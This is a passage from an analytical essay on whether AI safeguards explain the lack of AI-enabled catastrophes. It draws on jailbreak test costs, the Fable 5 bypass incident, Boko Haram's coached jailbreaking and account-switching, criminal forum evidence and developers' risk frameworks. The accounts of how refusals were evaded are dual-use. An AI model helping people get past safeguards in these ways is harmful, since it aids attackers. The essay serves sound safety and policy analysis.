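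By the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,000 hours of the bug bounty would be compatible with up to three discoveries per 1,000 hours, if every hour had the same chance of success. That is about one discovery every 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. If only 100 of the hours came from people skilled enough to succeed, the limit would be one discovery every 33 hours. The institute's quick progress suggests that testers' skill matters at least as much as total hours.

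FAR.AI compared several companies' safeguards under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking.

The toolkit found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using it would probably need more than $14,000 to find one. It broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. These sums cover searching with FAR.AI's toolkit but not building it, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. An expert might find a cheaper method.

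GPT-5.6 Sol resisted this toolkit, although the UK institute had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's experts could invent new attacks and see how the defences responded, while the toolkit recombined old attacks. Sol's safeguards are therefore probably much more reliable against people who copy techniques from the internet than against experts.

### The June 2026 suspension

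A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block such searches.

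Nobody disputed that the bypass worked. The government treated it as serious enough to justify the controls, but Anthropic called it narrow and said it revealed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. When the company tested older and weaker models, several of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

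If those models got no more hints than Fable 5 did, this is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But it comes from a company whose newest product was off the market. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which doesn't show how dangerous officials thought the bypass was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, thought the White House had misunderstood what was worrying about Fable.

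Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic later let everyone search for software flaws with Fable 5.1, which is consistent with its view that the behaviour in Amazon's report was low-risk.

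Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. But it would add as much to a count of successful jailbreaks as a bypass that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do.

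### The argument from leaky safeguards

The test results allow a sceptic to argue that safeguards cannot be the main reason AI has not caused a catastrophe:

1. For years, people could get past the safeguards on leading models with little effort.
2. During those years, some people wanted to cause mass harm and had access to the models.
3. No catastrophe followed.
4. If safeguards had been the main thing preventing one, some of these people would have got past them and caused it.
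5. Safeguards are therefore not the main reason there has been no catastrophe.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument, but the argument depends heavily on its first premise, that safeguards were easy to defeat. Ignoring deterrence, safeguards that block half of all attempts can at most halve the expected harm. If the expected number of catastrophes was 0.1 with such safeguards, it would have been 0.2 without them, and the chance of seeing none would have fallen only from 90% to 82%. Safeguards that block 99% of attempts could be preventing 99 catastrophes for every one that occurs.

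There may have been no catastrophe because hardly anyone seriously tried to cause one. In that case the sceptic would be right about safeguards, but the models could still be dangerous.

One reply is that earlier models were not capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. This agrees with the sceptic about the past, since it attributes the lack of a catastrophe to low capability rather than safeguards. It also means that we cannot use those models' record to predict what newer ones would do without safeguards. The reply depends on capability having risen a great deal, which it has. UK AISI first saw models write workable protocols for its virology and other laboratory tasks in late 2024, and a model first completed expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

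Defenders of safeguards also argue that most people give up after a few refusals, so even a weak safeguard can prevent many attempts. OpenAI hypothesizes that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals or bans would cause real difficulty. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues instead that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, but it offers no measurements either.

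This reply works only if some of the people who give up would have succeeded. Suppose 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers give up after being refused. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and each of the 100 who persist has a 5% chance, the refusals prevent 90% of attempts but only 15% of the expected disasters. People with a serious project may persist, as did the chikungunya researchers described earlier, whose platform rerouted refused requests to a competitor.

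Another reply is that safeguards mainly stop unskilled people, for whom a model's help could make the biggest difference. This is true only if bypassing the safeguards takes skill and skilled people do not publish methods that anyone can copy. Neither condition held for the model whose safeguards were bypassed in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. FAR.AI found parts of some working jailbreaks in public forums and code repositories, where a simple search would find them in about 15 minutes. The reply is much more convincing for Fable 5, which resisted all 30 public techniques that Anthropic's partner tried. But it would fail even for Fable 5 if someone published a new universal jailbreak and novices could use it before Anthropic fixed it.

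Developers may also have strengthened their safeguards just as their models became dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections in 2025, when their tests could no longer rule out that new models might help people make biological weapons. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first rated a model as highly capable in that field. It says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen them.

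This protection can explain the lack of a catastrophe only if it arrives early enough and covers every model that could cause one. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 show that it does not cover every leading model. Open-weight models are another gap. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best of them matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models may therefore delay wide access to a new hacking skill by only about that long. The institute argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

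The sceptic's argument therefore holds to very different degrees for different models.

| Models | Ease of getting past safeguards | Ability to help cause a catastrophe | How far the argument holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models up to 2024 | Easy, sometimes in minutes | Probably low | Largely, since low capability and few attempts can explain the record |
| Best-protected models of 2026, biology | Hard with known methods | High enough that developers cannot rule it out | Weakly, since the first premise is false for most people |
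| Best-protected models of 2026, hacking | Hard with known methods, but hours for experts with inside access to GPT-5.6 | High | Partly, since skilled attackers might get through |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | Easy, for under $300 | Not measured in the jailbreak tests | Not yet clear, since the record is short |

The third premise also limits the argument to catastrophes. Lesser harms from misuse, such as hacking and sexualised images, have already occurred, so there is no absence of harm to explain.

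The weakly protected models will provide the best test of the argument. If closed tests showed that one of them could give real help with a biological weapon, and it stayed easy to jailbreak for several years without a disaster, safeguards could hardly explain why none had happened. It would be more likely that few people try or that the practical obstacles are too great.

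## Records of harm outside the platforms

Jailbreak tests measure what a determined person could get out of a model, but not whether anyone has used the answers to hurt people. Police, journalists, security firms and academic researchers keep records of harm that can cover every model, including those people run on their own computers. These records are limited because a bomb or a stolen database seldom carries any sign of the software that helped the attacker.

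### How AI use gets into a record

| Record | How a case enters it | Why AI use may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Police and court files | Investigators find chats on a seized device or get them from a company | The suspect deleted the chats or was never caught |
| Incident databases | Somebody, or a program, picks up a news story | No journalist covered the case |
| Security statistics | Victims and security firms report attacks or flaws | They rarely know how the attacker wrote the code or the email |
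| Criminal forums | A user posts about a tool | People whose methods work have reasons to keep quiet |
| Field interviews | A former member of a group agrees to talk | Few researchers can reach such people |

Suppose 200 attackers in a year use a chatbot to prepare. Police get a readable device in 60% of the cases, look for chats on half of those devices, and publish half of their findings. The public record contains 30 cases, so d, the chance that somebody notices a harm and traces it to a model, is 0.15. If police start looking for chats on 90% of the readable devices, the record grows to 54 cases without any change in how attackers use AI.

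It is also hard to tell from a recorded case how much the model helped. Las Vegas police reported that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained information already available on the internet. The case counts as AI-assisted even if a search engine would have helped him just as much.

Incident databases add another step because they depend on press reports. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. It is dated July 11, 2026, one day after a Cambridge researcher published a study of the group, but the study describes events from as early as 2023. A chart of incidents by entry date would make the study's publication look like a new danger in the summer of 2026. The entry also covers years of activity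 by two armed factions, but a count of entries would treat it the same as an entry about a single misused chatbot session.

According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the chatbots directly improved the group's capabilities and enabled more effective attacks. That claim is stronger than the one in the study.

### Boko Haram's use of AI

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, one aligned with Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at Cambridge, had worked on the movement for almost a decade, which helped her persuade former members to talk. Her study consisted of 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the interviews took place in summer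 2025 and early 2026.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all mainstream services. The group ran accounts and paid subscriptions on several of them with help from contacts outside Nigeria. It apparently didn't need to download a model and remove its refusals.

Both factions set up special units to query the models and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives came to the Islamic State faction's camps to teach selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreaks, and one session drew about 30 to 50 people. The operatives brought laptops and gave help afterwards.

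Members used the models to identify captured military hardware, repair weapons, refine explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* adds that commanders asked AI for ideas after a trench thwarted an assault on a military base, and that the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

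The models sometimes refused. Trained users then reworded the request, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched to another account. Former members called the refusals manageable. The share of attempts that safeguards block, r, therefore seems to have been well below 1 for an organised group with coaching and spare accounts. Refusals may still have slowed the group, and they may have stopped people who had no trainer to help them.

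It is not clear whether the developers had noticed Boko Haram using their models. In replies to the Washington Examiner for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies and detection systems but did not say whether they had found the group on their platforms. Some companies had probably caught part of the activity, since members spoke of moving on when an account was blocked. But a company can block an account over questions about explosives without learning that the user belongs to Boko Haram.

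The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One former member said that bombs had become more powerful after AI advised on the chemicals. But AI skills reached the group through the same networks that have long carried weapons skills and knowledge of drones. If bombs improved after foreign operatives visited, the visitors' own advice could be the reason. Chat logs, or a comparison with units that had the same trainers but no models, would help separate the effect of AI from that of the visitors' advice.

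The interviewees are also an unusual sample, because they had left the group and were willing to talk. Access was restricted, so some may have been repeating what they had heard from others. ADF Magazine quotes one who said that you could ask the AI how to build a bomb and it would tell you, which sounds simpler than the accounts of refusals and jailbreaks. However, members of two rival factions independently described training and special units, so the accounts are unlikely to be entirely invented.

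The study's firmest lesson is that outsiders can miss this kind of misuse for years. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) notes that earlier knowledge of these groups' AI use came mostly from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups, and that experts had thought they used it largely for propaganda and recruitment. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who runs a cybersecurity firm, as saying that militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational", although trainers had by then been visiting Boko Haram's camps for about two years. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of hearing about such a programme, hearing nothing favoured its absence by only 1.05 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

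These accounts mostly concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not test the latest safeguards. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. The plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. British government testers had found biological safeguards much harder to get past than those against other harmful content, so the report's findings do not show that biological safeguards are equally weak.

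Some former members were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group used AI only for conventional weapons. Stronger biological safeguards, the lack of a laboratory, and satisfaction with guns and bombs could each be part of the reason.

### Criminal forums and phishing counts

Forums where fraudsters and hackers trade tools have an advantage over police files because a post may explain why an attempt failed. A complaint that a chatbot refused is evidence that safeguards blocked the attempt, while a complaint that its code did not run is evidence of low capability, at least for that user.

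Counting complaints is still a bad way to estimate how often safeguards work. Suppose 1,000 forum members ask a model for help, and it refuses 100 of them. If 50 of those refused complain online and 18 of the 900 who got help mention it, refusals make up 74% of the posts but only 10% of the attempts. A lack of posts is no easier to interpret, as Boko Haram's long-unnoticed training shows.

Criminals' purchases may be more reliable evidence than their writing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, found that criminals increasingly ran malicious services on uncensored models. If mainstream models complied with the same requests, criminals would have little reason to use less capable ones. The trade therefore suggests that refusals hinder criminals and that some have found a way around them, although some buyers may simply want privacy.

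Even when models helped attackers, the help was not always very useful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, gave leading models 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant, such as how to search a Linux system for stored passwords and keys. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Low capability therefore explains a lack of harm from this use of early 2025 models better than refusals do. The result does not carry over to the models of late 2026, because they are far better at hacking.

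The same paper looked for an effect of AI on phishing, where criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away free web addresses. Numbers stayed stable afterwards.

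The drop suggests that writing the email was never the main obstacle. If losing free web addresses cuts attacks sharply, a better writing tool will not raise them much. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write clumsy emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A fluent AI-written message would be worse at screening out everyone else. Alternatively, scammers may be slow to adopt AI, in which case the increase is still to come.

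Refusals are a less likely explanation in this case, because a phishing email can look just like an ordinary message from a bank, so little in the request would trigger a refusal. But the number of phishing attacks would not capture every effect of AI. It would stay the same if criminals sent as many messages as before and twice as many people fell for them.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

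Records of software flaws form a much larger series, and AI clearly affects it. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

The percentage of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the total number of flaws grew sharply. At 1.4%, attackers exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same rate gives fewer than 700. If the two years' figures are comparable, the number of exploited flaws at least doubled.

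That increase does not prove that attackers used AI. Defenders may have used AI to find and publish more flaws, and attackers may then have exploited the usual fraction of them without AI. Or defenders may have found mostly flaws too trivial to exploit, while AI made attackers much more productive, and the two effects on the share happened to cancel out. Both explanations are consistent with 100,000 flaws and a share of 1.4%. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn.

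The series is even less informative about safeguards. Companies with trusted access do some of the searching for flaws, so a rise in recorded flaws partly reflects how much help defenders are getting. It is also impossible to tell from an exploited flaw whether the attackers used a protected model, an altered one or no model at all. Without safeguards, the number of exploited flaws might have been 1,500 or 5,000, and the series gives no reason to prefer either guess.

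Investigators could learn more by recording, where possible, how the attacker developed the exploit for each flaw. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine a broader range of information. She told the Washington Examiner that companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports and researchers conduct interviews, but that nobody can safely combine them. In the case of Boko Haram, the centre might have connected a series of banned accounts with a training camp in Nigeria.

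### How much proof to ask for

Because the records are so poor, people disagree about who should have to prove what. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask researchers to assess an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Under their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat, then sets out how serious it already is, what defences exist, what evidence there is that the model makes it worse, how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They found that the research at the time was not good enough to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

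A laboratory demonstration can be a poor guide to what attackers will bother to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. The paper that introduced the problem in 2013 has more than 18,000 citations, yet they found a striking absence of documented cases of criminals using the technique to do harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with a result that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

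*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting the standard of proof too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It argues that AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence by making risks easier to identify and study. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mistake, inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts systematically work out possible catastrophes that have no precedent, so that probabilities can be assigned to them.

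Adoption can also be slow at first and then accelerate suddenly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. An estimate of the danger based on the 2020 figure would have been far too low within a year. The paper attributes the spread of such methods so far to human skill rather than AI. It predicts that AI will increase the number of attempts and their chance of success more than their severity, because major barriers to carrying out attacks remain.

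Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can fairly reply that their test does not require anyone to wait for deaths, because an uplift trial or a closed test can provide the evidence beforehand. And without a comparison to existing tools, a government could justify almost any restriction by describing a frightening scenario.

The other side can answer that outsiders usually cannot run those tests, because developers control the versions without safeguards and decide what to publish. The comparison can also mislead when the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, every release looks nearly harmless, but after the tenth an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first. Testers can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could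 do in 2022.

The Boko Haram case partly supports both sides. The belief that militants were slow to adopt AI rested on records that would not have shown faster adoption, which supports Casper and colleagues. But even after 57 interviews, nobody can say how much the models added to what foreign trainers could have taught, which is the question Kapoor and colleagues want answered.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that criminal misuse such as fraud and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited, which leaves the argument unsettled. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe for measures useful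 under either view, such as having police record AI use in a standard way.

### Predictions about the first major attack

Predictions partly address the problem of interpreting events afterwards. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may happen. Juelich is a co-author. The paper defines an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Boko Haram's use of AI for guns and conventional bombs would not qualify, however many people died, because the predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

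A prediction can help separate the safeguard explanation from the low-capability one only if the two explanations lead to different expectations. Predictions about the type of weapon don't help, since a cyberattack could come first under either explanation, but predictions about the type of model are more useful. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper told Pazzanese that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

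Suppose 80% of would-be attackers use well-protected models and 20% use equally capable models with weak protection. If the safeguards make no difference, the first major attack has a 20% chance of involving a weakly protected model. If they block 90% of attempts, that chance rises to about 71%. A first major attack involving a weakly protected model would therefore favour the safeguard explanation by about 3.6 to 1. That would move someone from even odds to 78%, a large shift for one event but still far from proof.

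That would not show that safeguards had reduced the number of attacks. If everyone they blocked switched to a weakly protected model and succeeded there, 92% of attacks would involve such models, but the total would be the same as without safeguards.

The timing of the first major attack would also help show whether low capability or safeguards explain the absence of such attacks so far. If low capability explains it, the attack should come soon after the release of a model that can do something earlier models could not, whatever its safeguards. If safeguards explain it, the attack is more likely to follow a new jailbreak, or the release of an open-weight model that only matches what protected models could already do. Low capability would not easily explain the second pattern, because protected models with the same skill would have been in public use for months without a comparable attack.

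The best evidence would be the attackers' chat histories. If the attackers had tried several well-protected models, been refused, and then got the same help elsewhere, investigators would know that the safeguards had blocked these particular people and that the protected models could have helped them. If the protected models had answered freely but wrongly, low capability would better explain why they have no recorded link to harm.

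## How risk assessments should use the record

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to decide whether the expected harm is acceptable. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the model may have the ability but safeguards keep people from using it. A year without recorded harm is much weaker evidence for the safeguards argument than for the inability argument, and the leading companies have switched to the safeguards argument.

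### The change of argument in 2025

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, four AI companies changed their argument about biological weapons within about three months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI said the same about ChatGPT Agent in July, as did Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI about Grok 4 in August. The companies had claimed that the models just before these, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-pro, lacked such abilities, though the article describes those claims as unproven.

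The inability argument often relied on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words and that a chatbot supposedly can't teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that assessments based on this idea may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that people can overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, though not how many could do so.

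A record of little or no misuse can support the inability argument if people were able to use the model's full abilities and had reasons to try. For the safeguards argument, a developer has to show that the safeguards stop most attackers and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards. One would expect a year with little or no recorded misuse if both were true, but also if the model were harmless or nobody had tried to misuse it.

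The record also goes out of date faster if safeguards are the reason there has been little misuse. A model's weights stay the same after release, but a new jailbreak could defeat the safeguards that prevented misuse last year.

### What the frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Seven commit to bringing out a model's full capability in tests, and three of those seven (OpenAI, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42) directly address the problem of refusals.

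OpenAI and Anthropic set the clearest requirements to measure underlying risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests on "a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for "testing on models without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training)", though version 3 has since replaced that text. G42 says more briefly that its tests will use techniques such as further training to overcome refusals.

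OpenAI then assesses residual risk separately. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, the company may release it only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For biology, it measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and it keeps that baseline fixed so that small improvements cannot add up unnoticed. OpenAI also treats any single test result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

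Version 3 of Anthropic's policy makes a similar separation. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. The policy recommends that developers of such a model make a strong argument that it will not make users or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the company's products or with stolen weights.

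Some policies separate the two risks less clearly. Microsoft's lowest risk level for weapons includes a model that does not respond to questions about attacks, so a very capable model that always refuses could qualify. Microsoft also commits to training models further for capability tests, which should reveal what such a model can do if testers use the training to remove refusals. xAI's release criterion for biology and chemistry is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures only residual risk, and not very strictly, since a persistent user can keep trying.

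The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the law. The code requires tests that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out what the model can do. The methods it lists include further training and better prompting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that testers must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. The code's wording on elicitation does not mention refusals, but testing a model with its refusals left on would clearly be under-elicitation.

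The code also makes companies define risk tiers in advance. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, explains that before release a company must compare each risk with those tiers, work out how far its safeguards lower the risk, and leave a safety margin. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of comparing test scores with a capability threshold without estimating the risk itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies use capability thresholds because risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability.

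In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance that recommends measuring misuse risk before release and watching for misuse afterwards.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The example by Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses the results of attacks on safeguards to estimate residual risk. It compares how long a harmful attack would take, and how many people would persist that long, in three situations: without AI, with a helpful-only model, and with the safeguards in place.

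Suppose 1,000 novices a year start work on a biological attack, 1% of those who put in the necessary time succeed, and getting past the safeguards takes ten months.

| Situation | Time needed | People who persist | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20 months | 5 | 0.05 |
| Helpful-only model | 8 months | 40 | 0.40 |
| Model with safeguards | 18 months | 7 | 0.07 |
| Model with safeguards, after someone publishes a jailbreak | 9 months | 35 | 0.35 |

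Without safeguards, the model would add 0.35 expected attacks a year, and the safeguards remove 0.33 of them. The developer compares the remaining 0.07 with a limit it set beforehand. It also keeps updating the estimate after release, because a published jailbreak could bring back most of the risk overnight. If that happens, the developer has to fix the weakness quickly or restrict the model.

A year without incident is weak evidence that the safeguards work as estimated. Such a year has a 93% probability if they work that well and a 67% probability if they have no effect, so it favours the safeguards by only 1.4 to 1. The case for the safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on the tests and the expert estimates.

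*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about misuse risk by whether a system could be used for a particular harm at all (plausibility), how well it would work compared with other tools (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use).

Evidence for one of these can be weak evidence for the others. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This made misuse plausible, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it gave no evidence that the students did better with the chatbot than they would have with a search engine.

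Observed use can reveal threats that testers failed to imagine. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. But Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected misuse may differ systematically from the misuse that investigators find, and that attackers who ignored one model may adopt the next.

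The framework deliberately leaves aside how to prevent misuse, so anyone applying it to a filtered model has to track whether each piece of evidence describes the model with or without its safeguards. High performance with no observed misuse would be puzzling for a model without safeguards and might mean that few people want to cause the harm, but it is unsurprising for a model behind a strong filter. Goldstein and Sastry recommend testing versions without guardrails because attackers may get hold of one.

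### Anthropic's two risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used both arguments about biological weapons. For known weapons, it divided the company's models into two groups. Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and older models had baseline protections such as refusal training, because Anthropic thought these models would give attackers little help even if fully accessible. Opus 4.6 and three other recent models also had classifiers and tighter security, because Anthropic could no longer rule out that they would seriously help attackers.

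The dividing line came partly from the 2025 trial in which participants were asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold for the stronger protections was a score 2.8 times the control group's. Participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, with a margin of error from about 2.0 to 3.0, which included the threshold. For Sonnet 4, the range was about 1.2 to 2.1, entirely below it. The trial was too small to settle whether Opus 4 reached the threshold, so applying the stronger protections to it was sensible.

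Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves such trials for models that might not need the stronger protections. This saves resources, but once a model has the filters, the company has less reason to find out how much the model would help someone without them.

The safeguards argument depended on Anthropic's expectation that novices would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. The company therefore worried most about jailbreaks that work on almost any biology question, keep the answers accurate and can be found with an ordinary web search. It had forecast that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and by February it knew of none since May 2025.

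If a public jailbreak works one day in ten, someone who needs help on 30 separate days has to wait about 300 days, while someone who needs one long session waits about ten. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker may be missing only one piece of the plan, which a single conversation could supply. Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident about this and that its safeguards would protect less well if short conversations were enough.

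Anthropic was careful about some of its missing evidence. It paid outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks, and they found none that worked broadly. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say whether no such jailbreaks existed or the firms had failed to get into the places where people trade them. It also acknowledged taking longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers found. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

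In August, it revised that rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's discovery that the biology classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so the company could not have found the problem in its usual records.

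Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had both harmless and harmful uses.

The contractors' use of a model with its filters off was an accidental trial, but it is weak evidence of how the public would behave. Even if the review missed nothing, zero cases among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of up to 6 in 100,000, which would be 6,000 people among 100 million users. Contractors also work under their own names for an employer, and most of them probably didn't know the filters were off, so the safeguards they assumed were running may have deterred them.

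The incident is more informative about the safeguards argument. A footnote in the February report said that periods when the classifiers were down would probably be rare, but one such period was already in its ninth month. Six months earlier, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* had warned that although some companies' protections seemed adequate if switched on, outsiders could not tell whether they were always on. Testing a filter measures how well it works only where it runs, so a developer also needs a list of every route to the model, including those its own staff and contractors use.

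Anthropic now says that the risk in February was low rather than very low, and that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. It was right to raise its estimate, even though no harm came to light. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now order an outside review of these reports, but had not done so.

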